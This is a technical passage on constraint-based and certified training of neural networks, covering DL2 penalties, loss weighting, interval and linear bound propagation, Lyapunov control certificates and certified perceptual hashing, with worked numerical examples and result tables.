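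Splitting the search does not work for a disjunction. An input violates the ACAS Xu requirement only if all four comparisons fail for it, and four separate searches could each find an input that violates only one of them. A single search has to make all four fail together, for example by maximising the smallest of the four signed violations.

### Balancing the penalty and the task loss

The simplest method is to keep λ fixed. Fischer and colleagues used 0.2 for their global robustness requirement on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Casadio and colleagues used 0.2 for all their constraints. These values do not carry over to other penalties, whose gradients may be on a different scale.

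Values of λ also do not carry over to every formula for the total loss. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues write the total as λ times the task loss plus (1 − λ) times the penalty, so a λ of 0.2 gives the penalty four times the weight of the task loss. If the total is instead the task loss plus λ times the penalty, the same λ gives the penalty a fifth of the task loss's weight.

GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts the loss weights during training. It measures the gradient size of each weighted loss and sets a higher target size for a loss that has fallen more slowly. Suppose the task loss is at 50% of its starting value and the penalty is at 90%. Dividing each by their average, 70%, gives 0.71 and 1.29. GradNorm raises these to a chosen power, and with a power of 1.5 they become 0.60 and 1.46. If the average gradient size is 2, the targets are 1.2 for the task loss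 and 2.9 for the penalty, and GradNorm changes the weights to approach them. Because the method divides by the starting values, a penalty of zero in the first batch needs special treatment. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues use GradNorm and include it in their Python package, *property-driven-ml*.

The ratio rule of Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues sets the penalty's weight, λ, so that the weighted penalty's gradient is always half the size of the task loss's gradient. If the task loss and the penalty have gradients of size 3 and 0.006, λ is 250. Late in training, the rule can give a few images too much influence. If only one image in a batch of 512 still violates the requirement, the average penalty has a very small gradient, so λ becomes very large. That one image then has half as much influence on the network's weights as the task loss of the whole batch. An upper limit on λ prevents this.

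Adaptive weights do not guarantee a good balance between accuracy and the requirement. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) used GradNorm to train a traffic-sign classifier. They required the total probability of each group of related signs to be either very high or very low. Training with DL2 raised the share of images that met this requirement from 22.15% to 84.12%, but accuracy fell from 56.73% to 31.92%. The two goals do not conflict in principle, because a network that gave every image its correct class with full confidence would also meet the requirement.

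λ is probably too large if accuracy drops towards that of a constant network while constraint security approaches 100%, and probably too small if accuracy matches that of ordinary training and the penalty barely falls. If the penalty is zero from the first batch, the cause is usually a search that cannot leave its starting point, which no value of λ can correct.

### The DL2 experiments of 2019

Fischer and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image datasets for 200 epochs. Their global robustness requirement was that the true class keep a high probability for every valid image within 0.3 of x. For their global Lipschitz requirement, the search could change each pixel of two training images by up to 0.3, and the distance between the resulting images' logits had to be less than L times the distance between those images. L was 0.1 for MNIST, 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10.

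In the table, the accuracy and constraint security cells list the result of ordinary training first, then that of DL2. The last column compares time per epoch.

| Requirement | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) | Time with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56 / 99.60 | 0.00 / 99.96 | 61 times as long |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 / 92.93 | 0.00 / 99.91 | 38 times |
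| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 / 92.18 | 0.00 / 99.95 | 10 times |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 99.62 / 99.56 | 0.00 / 100.00 | 6 times |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 / 81.10 | 0.00 / 98.64 | 53 times |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 / 92.05 | 0.00 / 99.55 | 7 times |

Training for robustness barely lowers accuracy in these results, but the robustness figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. The ball contains x itself, so a network that gives the true class a probability above 0.52 throughout the ball must classify x correctly. The share of images that meet the requirement therefore cannot exceed the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the reported share is 99.95% and the reported accuracy is 92.18%. If both figures describe the same images, either the attack missed x itself as a counterexample for at least 7.77% of them, or the experiment tested a weaker condition than the published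 one. The Lipschitz requirement does not use the true class, so the share of images that meet it can exceed the accuracy.

Fischer and colleagues estimate that training with global requirements takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. Their timings range from 2 times as long, for a requirement on line segments described below, to 61 times. Longer searches take more time because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the robustness search took 50 steps on MNIST but 7 on CIFAR-10. The number of steps does not explain all of the variation. The Lipschitz search took 50 steps on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, yet training took 6 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and 53 times as long on Fashion-MNIST. At 866 seconds per epoch, 200 epochs on MNIST take about 48 hours, compared with 47 minutes for ordinary training. Requirements that refer only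 to training images need no search, and training with them takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

DL2 was least successful with the requirement on the line segment between two training images, where it raised constraint security from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST. Training for this requirement used a much smaller λ, 0.01, and only five search steps, so the results do not show whether the requirement itself was too hard.

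### The 2025 framework on digits and a drone

In the first experiment by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, the MNIST one described earlier, DL2 raised constraint security for standard robustness from 0.49% to 92.38% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The 92.38% is an upper limit on the share of test images that meet the requirement, because it was measured with an attack and a stronger attack could find more violations.

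The second experiment used the controller for the gliding drone, which has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its output sets the position of the drone's centre of mass, on a scale from 0.181 to 0.193. The team trained separate networks for four requirements:

1. If the drone is far above its intended path, the output is at least 0.187.
2. If it is close to the path and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
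3. If it is just above the path, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187.
4. Close to the path, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

The table gives constraint security as a percentage and root-mean-square prediction error as a percentage of the output range. The ordinary network's error was 3.0%.

| Requirement | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | Error with DL2 |
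|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81 to 85.94 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 | 15.4 |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the team tested 64 points. If so, DL2 leads on the third requirement by two test points, which is too few to rank the logics.

The third requirement also has a flaw as printed. It defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the velocities in the data range from 0.97 to 3.49. No valid input meets that condition, so every network would satisfy the requirement. Since the ordinary network violated the requirement at every test point, the software must have used a different limit.

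The increase in error matters because a controller that always returns 0.187 meets all four requirements. Training for the first and third together could force this output for some inputs. Their limits on height depend on the data point, so the boxes for different data points can overlap. The first requirement at a data point with x = 10 covers every height above −8 metres, and the third at x = 1 covers heights from −1 to 1 metre. For an input in both boxes, the output must be at least 0.187 and at most 0.187. The experiment avoided this conflict by training a separate network for each requirement, but a real drone would need one controller that meets all four and still follows its path.

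## Training on proved bounds

Certified training calculates a limit that the network's output provably cannot cross anywhere in the ball and applies the hinge to that limit, so it does not have to search the ball for the worst image.

The hinge suits this purpose because lowering the logit never lowers the penalty. The largest value of max(0, δ − logit) in the ball is therefore max(0, δ − lowest logit). Replacing the lowest logit with a proved lower bound gives a certified penalty, which can be larger than this value but never smaller. If the certified penalty is zero, every image in the ball has a logit of at least δ. This proof covers only the ball around one image and the current weights, so a test image needs its own bound.

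Errors in attacks and bounds also affect training differently. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the loss is misleadingly low at weights where the attack performs badly, which can draw training towards those weights. A loose upper bound makes the loss misleadingly high, so training tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose.

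### The exact formula for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b and label y = ±1, the worst hinge penalty over a ball of radius ε has an exact formula:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*).

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the largest change in the score that a step of length 1 can cause. For an L-infinity ball, it is the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm), because every input can move by the full ε in its own worst direction. For an L2 ball, it is the L2 norm.

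Let w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1), b = 0 and y = 1. The score is 2, so the ordinary hinge loss is zero. Within an L-infinity ball of radius ε = 0.4, the score can fall by 0.4 · (3 + 1) = 1.6 to 0.4, so the penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The score reaches this minimum at (0.6, 1.4), where it is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4. With an L2 ball of the same radius, the penalty is only about 0.26.

The gradient with respect to w is (−0.6, −1.4), the negative of the worst input. Training on the formula is therefore the same as adversarial training with a perfect attack. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 on w alone changes w to (3.06, −0.86) and lowers the penalty to about 0.37.

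*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam et al., 2021) extends the formula to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its constraints keep each unit either on or off throughout the cube around each training point, so the network is linear there and the worst input is a corner. This makes training a convex problem, but its optimum is only an upper bound on that of the original problem, because the constraints exclude networks whose units switch inside a cube.

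The formula also applies to the last layer of a deep network. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) allow changes to the features that enter a linear last layer. For two classes, they calculate the worst-case hinge loss without an inner search, but for cross-entropy with several classes they get only an upper bound. This gives no guarantee about changes to pixels, because a ball of features does not correspond to a ball of images.

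### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends this calculation to deeper networks by computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. In a linear layer, the lower limit of a sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. These choices are reversed for the upper limit. ReLU is monotone, so its limits are ReLU(lower) and ReLU(upper).

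IBP gives the exact formula above for a single linear layer and an L-infinity ball. Its bounds are less precise for later layers because it treats their inputs as independent, although they all depend on the same image.

Consider a network that computes relu(z) − relu(z − 0.3) for z between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Quantity | True range | IBP limits |
|---|---|---|
| relu(z) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| relu(z − 0.3) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
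| difference | always 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The limits for each unit are exact, but IBP's lower limit for the difference combines z = 0.4 in the first unit with z = 0.6 in the second. If the output must be at least 0.25, the true penalty is 0 but the certified penalty is 0.15.

Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, gives a more basic example of this dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1 for x between 0 and 1. The error can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses the result is about 1.41 times as wide as the previous box. After ten such layers, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is still the same size.

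Training can reduce the certified penalty by changing the network, even when the network already meets its requirement. Suppose the two units in the table have adjustable weights a and c, both 1 at first, so that the output is a·relu(z) − c·relu(z − 0.3). IBP's lower limit is 0.4a − 0.3c, and the gradient of the penalty is (−0.4, 0.3). A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.6 gives a = 1.24 and c = 0.82, which raises the limit to 0.25 and brings the penalty to zero. But the output, which was 0.3 everywhere, now ranges from 0.414 to 0.498. If 0.3 was the correct prediction, the network is now less accurate, although IBP can prove that it meets the requirement.

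### Linear bounds

Linear bounds use linear functions of the input instead of constants to bound each neuron's output, so they preserve how neurons depend on shared inputs. In the example, both units are active for every z in the interval, so their difference simplifies exactly to z − (z − 0.3) = 0.3.

A ReLU unit whose incoming value s can be negative or positive needs an approximation. If s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the straight line u(s − l)/(u − l) is never below ReLU(s). If the interval in the example is widened to z between 0.2 and 0.6, the second unit's incoming value is between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output is at most 0.75(z − 0.2). The difference is therefore at least z − 0.75(z − 0.2) = 0.25z + 0.15, which has a minimum of 0.2 at z = 0.2. This is the true minimum of the difference, while IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1.

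Training directly on tighter bounds tends to produce worse classifiers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear bounds has consistently done worse than training with IBP. They cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. For example, a common rule for the lower line of a ReLU unit uses 0 when |l| is larger than u, and s when u is larger. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump, whereas IBP's bounds change continuously.

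### Bounding "and" and "or"

A requirement with several comparisons needs a bound on the combined penalty. For a conjunction, the simplest method is to bound each violation separately and add the hinges. Suppose an output takes every value between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that it stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Each comparison has a worst violation of 0.5, so this method gives a bound of 1. But no single input violates both comparisons, so the largest combined penalty is actually 0.5.

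This overstatement does not weaken the guarantee. With exact bounds on each violation, the sum is zero if and only if both comparisons, and therefore their conjunction, hold throughout the ball. Taking the maximum of the separate hinges instead of their sum also gives the right size, 0.5.

Classification robustness involves comparing pairs of logits, and it is better to bound their difference directly than to subtract separate bounds. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3, the true logit is 2h and a rival's logit is h. Subtracting the rival's upper bound from the true logit's lower bound gives 2 − 3 = −1, but the difference is h, so its lower bound is 1. Melis and colleagues define the worst difference by subtracting separate bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, treats the last layer and the subtraction as one linear step,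 which gives the tighter bound with almost no extra computation.

Bounding each part of a disjunction separately can fail to prove it even when it is always true. The formula "z ≥ 0 or −z ≥ 0" is true for every number, but on the interval from −1 to 1 each part has a worst violation of 1, the first at z = −1 and the second at z = 1. The product and the minimum of these bounds are therefore both 1. Tightening the bounds cannot help because they are already exact. Separate bounds can prove a disjunction only if a single part holds for every input in the set, which is a stronger requirement than the disjunction itself.

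Splitting the interval at zero fixes this. The second part always holds from −1 to 0, and the first part always holds from 0 to 1, so one of the two violations is 0 on each piece. Their product and minimum are therefore also 0 on both pieces, which proves the formula for the whole interval.

Another option is to combine the violations before bounding them. Without clipping, the two violations are −z and z. The smaller of two numbers is never above their average, which here is zero for every z, so a linear bound proves the formula without a split. This averaging bound fails if the violations are clipped first, because the average of max(0, −z) and max(0, z) is 0.5 at both ends of the interval. For an "or", the hinge should therefore be applied after the minimum.

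Splitting also tightens ordinary interval bounds. In the IBP example, an interval of width r gives a lower limit of 0.3 − r. Splitting the original interval in half reduces the certified penalty from 0.15 to 0.05, and splitting it into quarters reduces the penalty to zero. The method suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce about 10^236 boxes.

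### Ramping up ε and mixing bounds with attacks

At ε = 0 the ball contains only the training image, so the bounds are exact. In the IBP example, with z centred on 0.5, the certified penalty is max(0, 2ε − 0.05). It is zero up to ε = 0.025 and reaches 0.15 at ε = 0.1. In a deep network with random initial weights, the bounds at the final ε can be so wide that the loss barely reflects the network's actual behaviour.

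Certified training therefore usually starts with a small ε and raises it gradually. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the first IBP method needed hundreds of epochs for this increase, during which it also shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. Later methods shortened the schedule with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and with initial weights that control how fast the intervals grow. Some schedules begin with a few epochs on the ordinary loss alone, which the paper calls warm-up.

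The stronger verifiers that researchers now run after training can prove requirements that IBP alone cannot. Training therefore does not have to make the IBP bound good enough on its own, and recent methods mix it with an attack. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, study losses that move continuously from the attack's loss to the certified loss as a coefficient α rises from 0 to 1. Three examples are:

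- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the attack's loss and α on the certified loss.
- **CC-IBP** averages the network's outputs first, combining those at the attacked image with their proved bounds, and then computes one loss.
- **SABR**, an earlier method by Müller and colleagues, computes IBP bounds over a smaller box around the attacked image.

These papers use cross-entropy, but a hinge makes the differences easier to see. In the earlier example with δ = 2, the attack's lowest logit is 1.9, the true minimum is 1.7 and the proved bound is 1.2, so the penalties are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. With α = 0.2, MTL-IBP gives 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.24. CC-IBP averages the logits with the same weights to get 1.76, which also gives a penalty of 0.24. Both values are below the true worst penalty of 0.3, so neither loss is an upper bound on it.

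Suppose the attack's lowest logit is 2.5 and the proved bound is still 1.2. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.16, but CC-IBP averages the logits to 2.24 and gives zero, although the proved bound does not rule out a counterexample. With hinges, a zero MTL-IBP loss proves the requirement for any positive α, because both terms must then be zero. A zero CC-IBP loss does not prove it, and neither does a zero SABR loss, since SABR's small box leaves out most of the ball.

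De Palma and colleagues found that the α that best approximates the true worst-case loss does not necessarily give the best network. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks both rose. The share of images proved robust also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bound had too little weight.

Including a small contribution from the bounds in training can help even when no proof is needed. Durand prevented catastrophic overfitting this way, though only in some experimental settings. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to attacks with more steps.

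### Why classifiers usually put cross-entropy on the bounds

Cross-entropy can replace the hinge because it is also monotone. It depends only on the differences between logits and rises whenever the true class's lead over any rival shrinks. Computing it from lower bounds on these leads therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy in the ball.

Suppose the proved lower bounds on the true class's lead over two rivals are 1 and −0.5. The hinges are 0 and 0.5, so only the second comparison has a gradient. The certified cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−1 + e^0.5), or about 1.10. Its slope has magnitude 0.12 with respect to the first bound and 0.55 with respect to the second, so training on it keeps widening the first lead, which already meets the requirement. The extra margin can compensate for looser bounds on other images.

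The hinge also has the same gradient with respect to the lead whether an image misses the threshold by 5 or by 0.1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that this can disrupt training. Their networks are built so that changing each pixel by at most ε moves each logit by at most ε. A lead above 2ε therefore proves, without bound propagation, that such a change cannot alter the predicted class. The natural loss is max(0, θ − lead), with a threshold θ of at least 2ε.

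When a network was trained with this hinge on CIFAR-10, only 1.62% of the training images had a lead above θ, and the share stayed below 2.5% even after 4,000 epochs. The hinge was a straight line for almost every image, so training maximised the average lead regardless of ε. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a mixture that starts with cross-entropy and shifts to a clipped hinge, which concentrates training on images that the network already classifies correctly. For ε = 8/255, this raised the share of test images with a proof from 33.30% to 40.06%.

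Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a smoothed version of the network used early in training, which has a much weaker guarantee on leads. Their result is therefore not direct evidence against hinges on the IBP bounds of a ReLU network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) also keeps a hinge in the loss for SortNet, a related architecture, and adds cross-entropy to improve ordinary accuracy. For small quantum networks, *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) recommends a margin loss over cross-entropy when the bounds come from interval arithmetic.

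Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it lacks the simple guarantee that comes with a loss of zero. But if an image's certified cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.69, every proved lead is positive and the class cannot change in the ball. Cross-entropy also needs a true class, so a hinge on the bound is more natural for requirements without one, as in image hashing.

### Results for image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

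Papers on certified training report "certified accuracy", which is verified satisfaction for classification robustness. The best recent results for ReLU networks come from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses an adversarially trained teacher. One loss term trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and a second applies cross-entropy to the student's IBP bounds. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features and adds the CC-IBP loss.

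Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy and then verified satisfaction, in percent. Melis and colleagues took the IBP and MTL-IBP figures from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark for which Mao and colleagues retuned older methods.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
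| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | not reported | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Handwritten digit recognition is close to solved by this measure. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could cause their network to make more than 35% errors on MNIST. AD-CERT's verified satisfaction at the same ε is 98.53%, so its error rate under attack is at most 1.47%.

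Photographs are much harder to verify. With ε = 2/255, a change of two brightness levels per pixel, the best network is provably robust on about 65% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassifies a fifth of the images even without an attack. With ε = 8/255, adding attacks and distillation to training has raised verified satisfaction for ReLU networks by only about half a percentage point over plain IBP, although ordinary accuracy has improved by five points or more. SortNet, which uses a special architecture, does clearly better than these networks on CIFAR-10 at this ε, but worse on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet64, a lower-resolution version of the much larger ImageNet collection, De Palma reports verified satisfaction of 14.12% for ε = 1/255.

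Training on proved bounds lets a verifier prove many more images robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, an AD-CERT teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of images, but the verifier proved none of the first ten robust within 1,000 seconds. Its student withstood the attacks on 68.39% of images and was proved robust on 65.08%. On the first 500 images, De Palma found proofs for 1.2% with a similar teacher and 64.4% with the student.

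The ranking of the best methods is less certain. At ε = 8/255, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.32 points in the table, but a second AD-CERT run in the same paper scored 0.24 points lower. De Palma's six repetitions of CC-Dist at this ε averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way. Results also depend on the set-up. At ε = 2/255, CC-Dist reached 59.80% when Melis and colleagues trained it, almost five points below De Palma's figure.

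Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at single settings is misleading, since every method can trade ordinary accuracy for proofs. They searched automatically over each method's settings and compared the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and proofs. They found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned settings, and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for large ε. No method was best everywhere. SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave more proofs.

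### Control certificates that training can prove

Hinge losses on proved bounds are more prominent in control, where the requirements are inequalities and the networks have few inputs. These requirements usually cover a whole region of states, not just balls around data points.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like measure that must fall at every step until the system comes to rest. Their requirement is that if V(x) < ρ, V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ in the next step and the system stays inside a given box. The precondition depends on V, which is itself a network in training, so it cannot be moved into a fixed set of inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore keep the implication in the loss. Its violation is the smaller of two numbers:

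- ρ − V(x), the amount by which V would have to rise for the precondition to fail;
- max(0, V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x)), plus hinges for leaving the box.

Suppose ρ = 1, κ = 0.1, and V is 0.8 now and 0.78 after the next step. The first number is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. V should have fallen to 0.72, so the second number is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. The violation is the smaller of the two, 0.06.

They use linear bounds to get an upper bound on this whole expression and apply a hinge with a small margin to it. They apply a second hinge to the worst state PGD finds. After each epoch, they take each box that still lacks a proof and split it along the input that gives the lowest loss. An extra loss term rewards a large region with V < ρ, because a V that is large everywhere would otherwise meet the requirement trivially.

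They compared their method with earlier work that trained on counterexamples. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor that measures only part of its state, the final verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region with guaranteed stability was 164 times as large. A few boxes can still lack a proof when training ends, so the guarantee comes from the final verification.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use the training loss itself as the proof for systems with random disturbances that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Their certificate is a network V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, is at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average everywhere between. A non-negative quantity that starts at or below 1 and falls on average reaches β with probability at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system therefore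 reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95%.

They divide the state space into cells, and interval bounds give limits for V and for its average rate of change in each one. The loss is a weighted sum of four kinds of hinge:

| Condition | Hinge for each cell it concerns |
|---|---|
| V is never negative | max(0, −lower limit of V) |
| V is at most 1 at the start | max(0, upper limit of V − 1) |
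| V is at least β where unsafe | max(0, β − lower limit of V) |
| V falls on average | max(0, upper limit of the rate + a small margin) |

If the loss is zero, every hinge is zero, so all four conditions hold in every cell, V is a valid certificate, and training stops. The loss does reach zero here, because each hinge becomes exactly zero once its bound is on the right side. Capucci and colleagues had objected to DL2 that a loss never reaches zero in practice.

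Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a network meets the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds become exact in the limit. The margin in the last hinge must also be smaller than the network's actual slack, or the loss stays positive no matter how small the cells are. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network.

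Refinement also matters because a cell that overlaps both the starting states and the unsafe states would need V to be at most 1 and at least 20 throughout, which no network can achieve. To limit the number of cells, the algorithm regularly splits only those with the largest penalties and merges neighbours that meet their conditions comfortably.

The table compares the method with an earlier one that trains on sampled states and checks the conditions afterwards. The pendulum comes with a fixed controller, and the other systems are two- to five-dimensional versions of a standard random process. All successful runs certified a probability of 95%.

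| System | Earlier method | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Random process, 2 dimensions | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Same, 3 dimensions | out of memory | 640 s, 7,319 cells |
| Same, 4 dimensions | not run | 4,241 s, 61,228 cells |
| Same, 5 dimensions | not run | 114,282 s, 342,208 cells |

The fifth dimension raised the running time from just over an hour to almost 32 hours. The same loss can train a controller and its certificate together because both affect V's average rate of change. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, including a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft. The XV-15 model took about 23 hours.

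For systems with more dimensions, they drop the cells and apply the same hinges to random states, adjusting only the last layer of V. This took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system with a million samples. The guarantee is weaker. With 1 − 10^−9 confidence, the conditions hold except on a set of states whose probability under the sampling distribution is at most 0.013%. The bound on the chance of reaching the goal safely is valid only if the conditions also hold on that set.

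## A complete example: certified training of an image-hashing network

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of known illegal images, such as child sexual abuse material. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when someone compresses, resizes or slightly edits an image. The platform computes the hash of each upload and reports a match if that hash is close enough to the hash of a known image. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks to imitate two existing hashing systems and proved limits on how far small changes to an image can move its hash.

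Of the two systems, Microsoft's PhotoDNA describes an image with 144 numbers and Facebook's PDQ uses 256 bits. Yang and colleagues compare hashes by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Two PhotoDNA hashes match if this distance is at most 1,800, and two PDQ hashes match if they differ in at most 90 bits.

### Two requirements with opposite thresholds

An attacker can change an illegal image until it no longer matches its own hash, which is called evasion. An attacker can also change a harmless image until it matches the hash of an illegal one, which is called a collision and causes false alarms. Let f(x) be the hash of x and δ the match threshold. To rule out evasion, every z in the norm ball around x must satisfy

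‖f(x) − f(z)‖₁ ≤ δ.

To rule out collisions between two different images a and b, every z in the ball around b must satisfy

‖f(a) − f(b)‖₁ > δ implies ‖f(a) − f(z)‖₁ > δ.

The first formula is standard robustness. The second sets a lower limit on a distance instead of an upper one, so its hinge reverses the difference to max(0, δ − ‖f(a) − f(z)‖₁), with a small margin added to δ.

A network that barely meets the first requirement will often fail the second. Each PDQ bit is 1 for about half of all images, so two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits. Under the first requirement, a small change can flip 90 bits of b's hash, which could leave it only 38 bits from a's. To keep a typical pair apart, small changes must flip fewer than 38 bits.

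The condition ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₁ > δ excludes near-duplicates, which would otherwise have to both match and not match. But it depends on the network's own hashes, so a network that gives every image the same hash meets both requirements, because the second never applies. An engineer can prevent this by using the distance between the PDQ or PhotoDNA hashes of a and b instead, since training cannot change those.

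### The published losses

Yang and colleagues compute the existing system's hash t of each training image and use it as the target. They also apply up to two random transformations to each image, such as rotation, cropping or a colour change, and keep the same target.

The evasion loss is a certified upper bound on the largest value of ‖f(z) − t‖₁ for z in the ball. It has no hinge or threshold, so training keeps pulling the hashes towards the target even after the no-evasion requirement holds. This makes the network imitate the existing system and leaves more room for the collision threshold. If the bound for an image is at most δ/2 (45 for PDQ), the no-evasion requirement holds, because f(x) and f(z) are both within δ/2 of t and so within δ of each other.

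The collision loss does use a hinge, max(0, δ − L), where L is a certified lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different images in the batch after small changes to both. The equation correctly applies the penalty when L is below the threshold δ, although one sentence in the paper describes it as applying when L is above δ.

Suppose a hash has two numbers and δ = 4.

| Image | Hash | First number in the ball | Second number in the ball |
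|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 4) | 9 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| b | (15, 5) | 13 to 16 | 4 to 7 |

If a's target is (10, 5), its evasion loss is 2 + 2 = 4. The distance from a's own hash is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the no-evasion requirement already holds and a hinge loss on it would be zero.

The unchanged images are 5 + 1 = 6 apart and do not match. But within the two balls, the first numbers can come within 13 − 12 = 1 of each other and the second numbers can be equal, so the certified lower bound is 1 and the collision loss is 3. If training narrows a's first range to 9 to 10.5 and b's to 14.5 to 16, the bound rises to 4 and the collision loss falls to zero. The evasion loss for a also falls, from 4 to 3, because narrower ranges help with both requirements. Without a margin, though, the collision loss is zero even when the bound is exactly 4, a distance that still counts as a match.

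The total loss is the evasion loss, plus λ times the collision loss, plus two regularisers weighted by μ, extra terms that keep the bounds usable early in training. All the main experiments use λ = 1. The weight μ starts at 0.5 for photographs and 1 for handwritten digits, and falls to zero while ε rises. For photographs, training runs for 2 epochs at ε = 0, 80 epochs while ε rises and 78 epochs at the final ε.

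The regularisers address two problems that *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) found in IBP training. The first is that intervals can become extremely wide in an untrained network. With a common choice of random initial weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the average interval width by √n/4, or about 45 for 32,768 inputs. The second is that training switches off too many ReLU units, because a unit that always outputs zero has a very tight bound, even though it carries no information.

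Both regularisers are also hinges. The one for interval width is max(0, τ − starting width / current width), averaged over layers. With τ = 0.5, a layer may double the starting width without a penalty, while a fourfold increase adds a penalty of 0.25 before averaging. The second regulariser penalises a layer when the contributions of its always-on and always-off units become too unequal.

### Testing the encoding against the requirements

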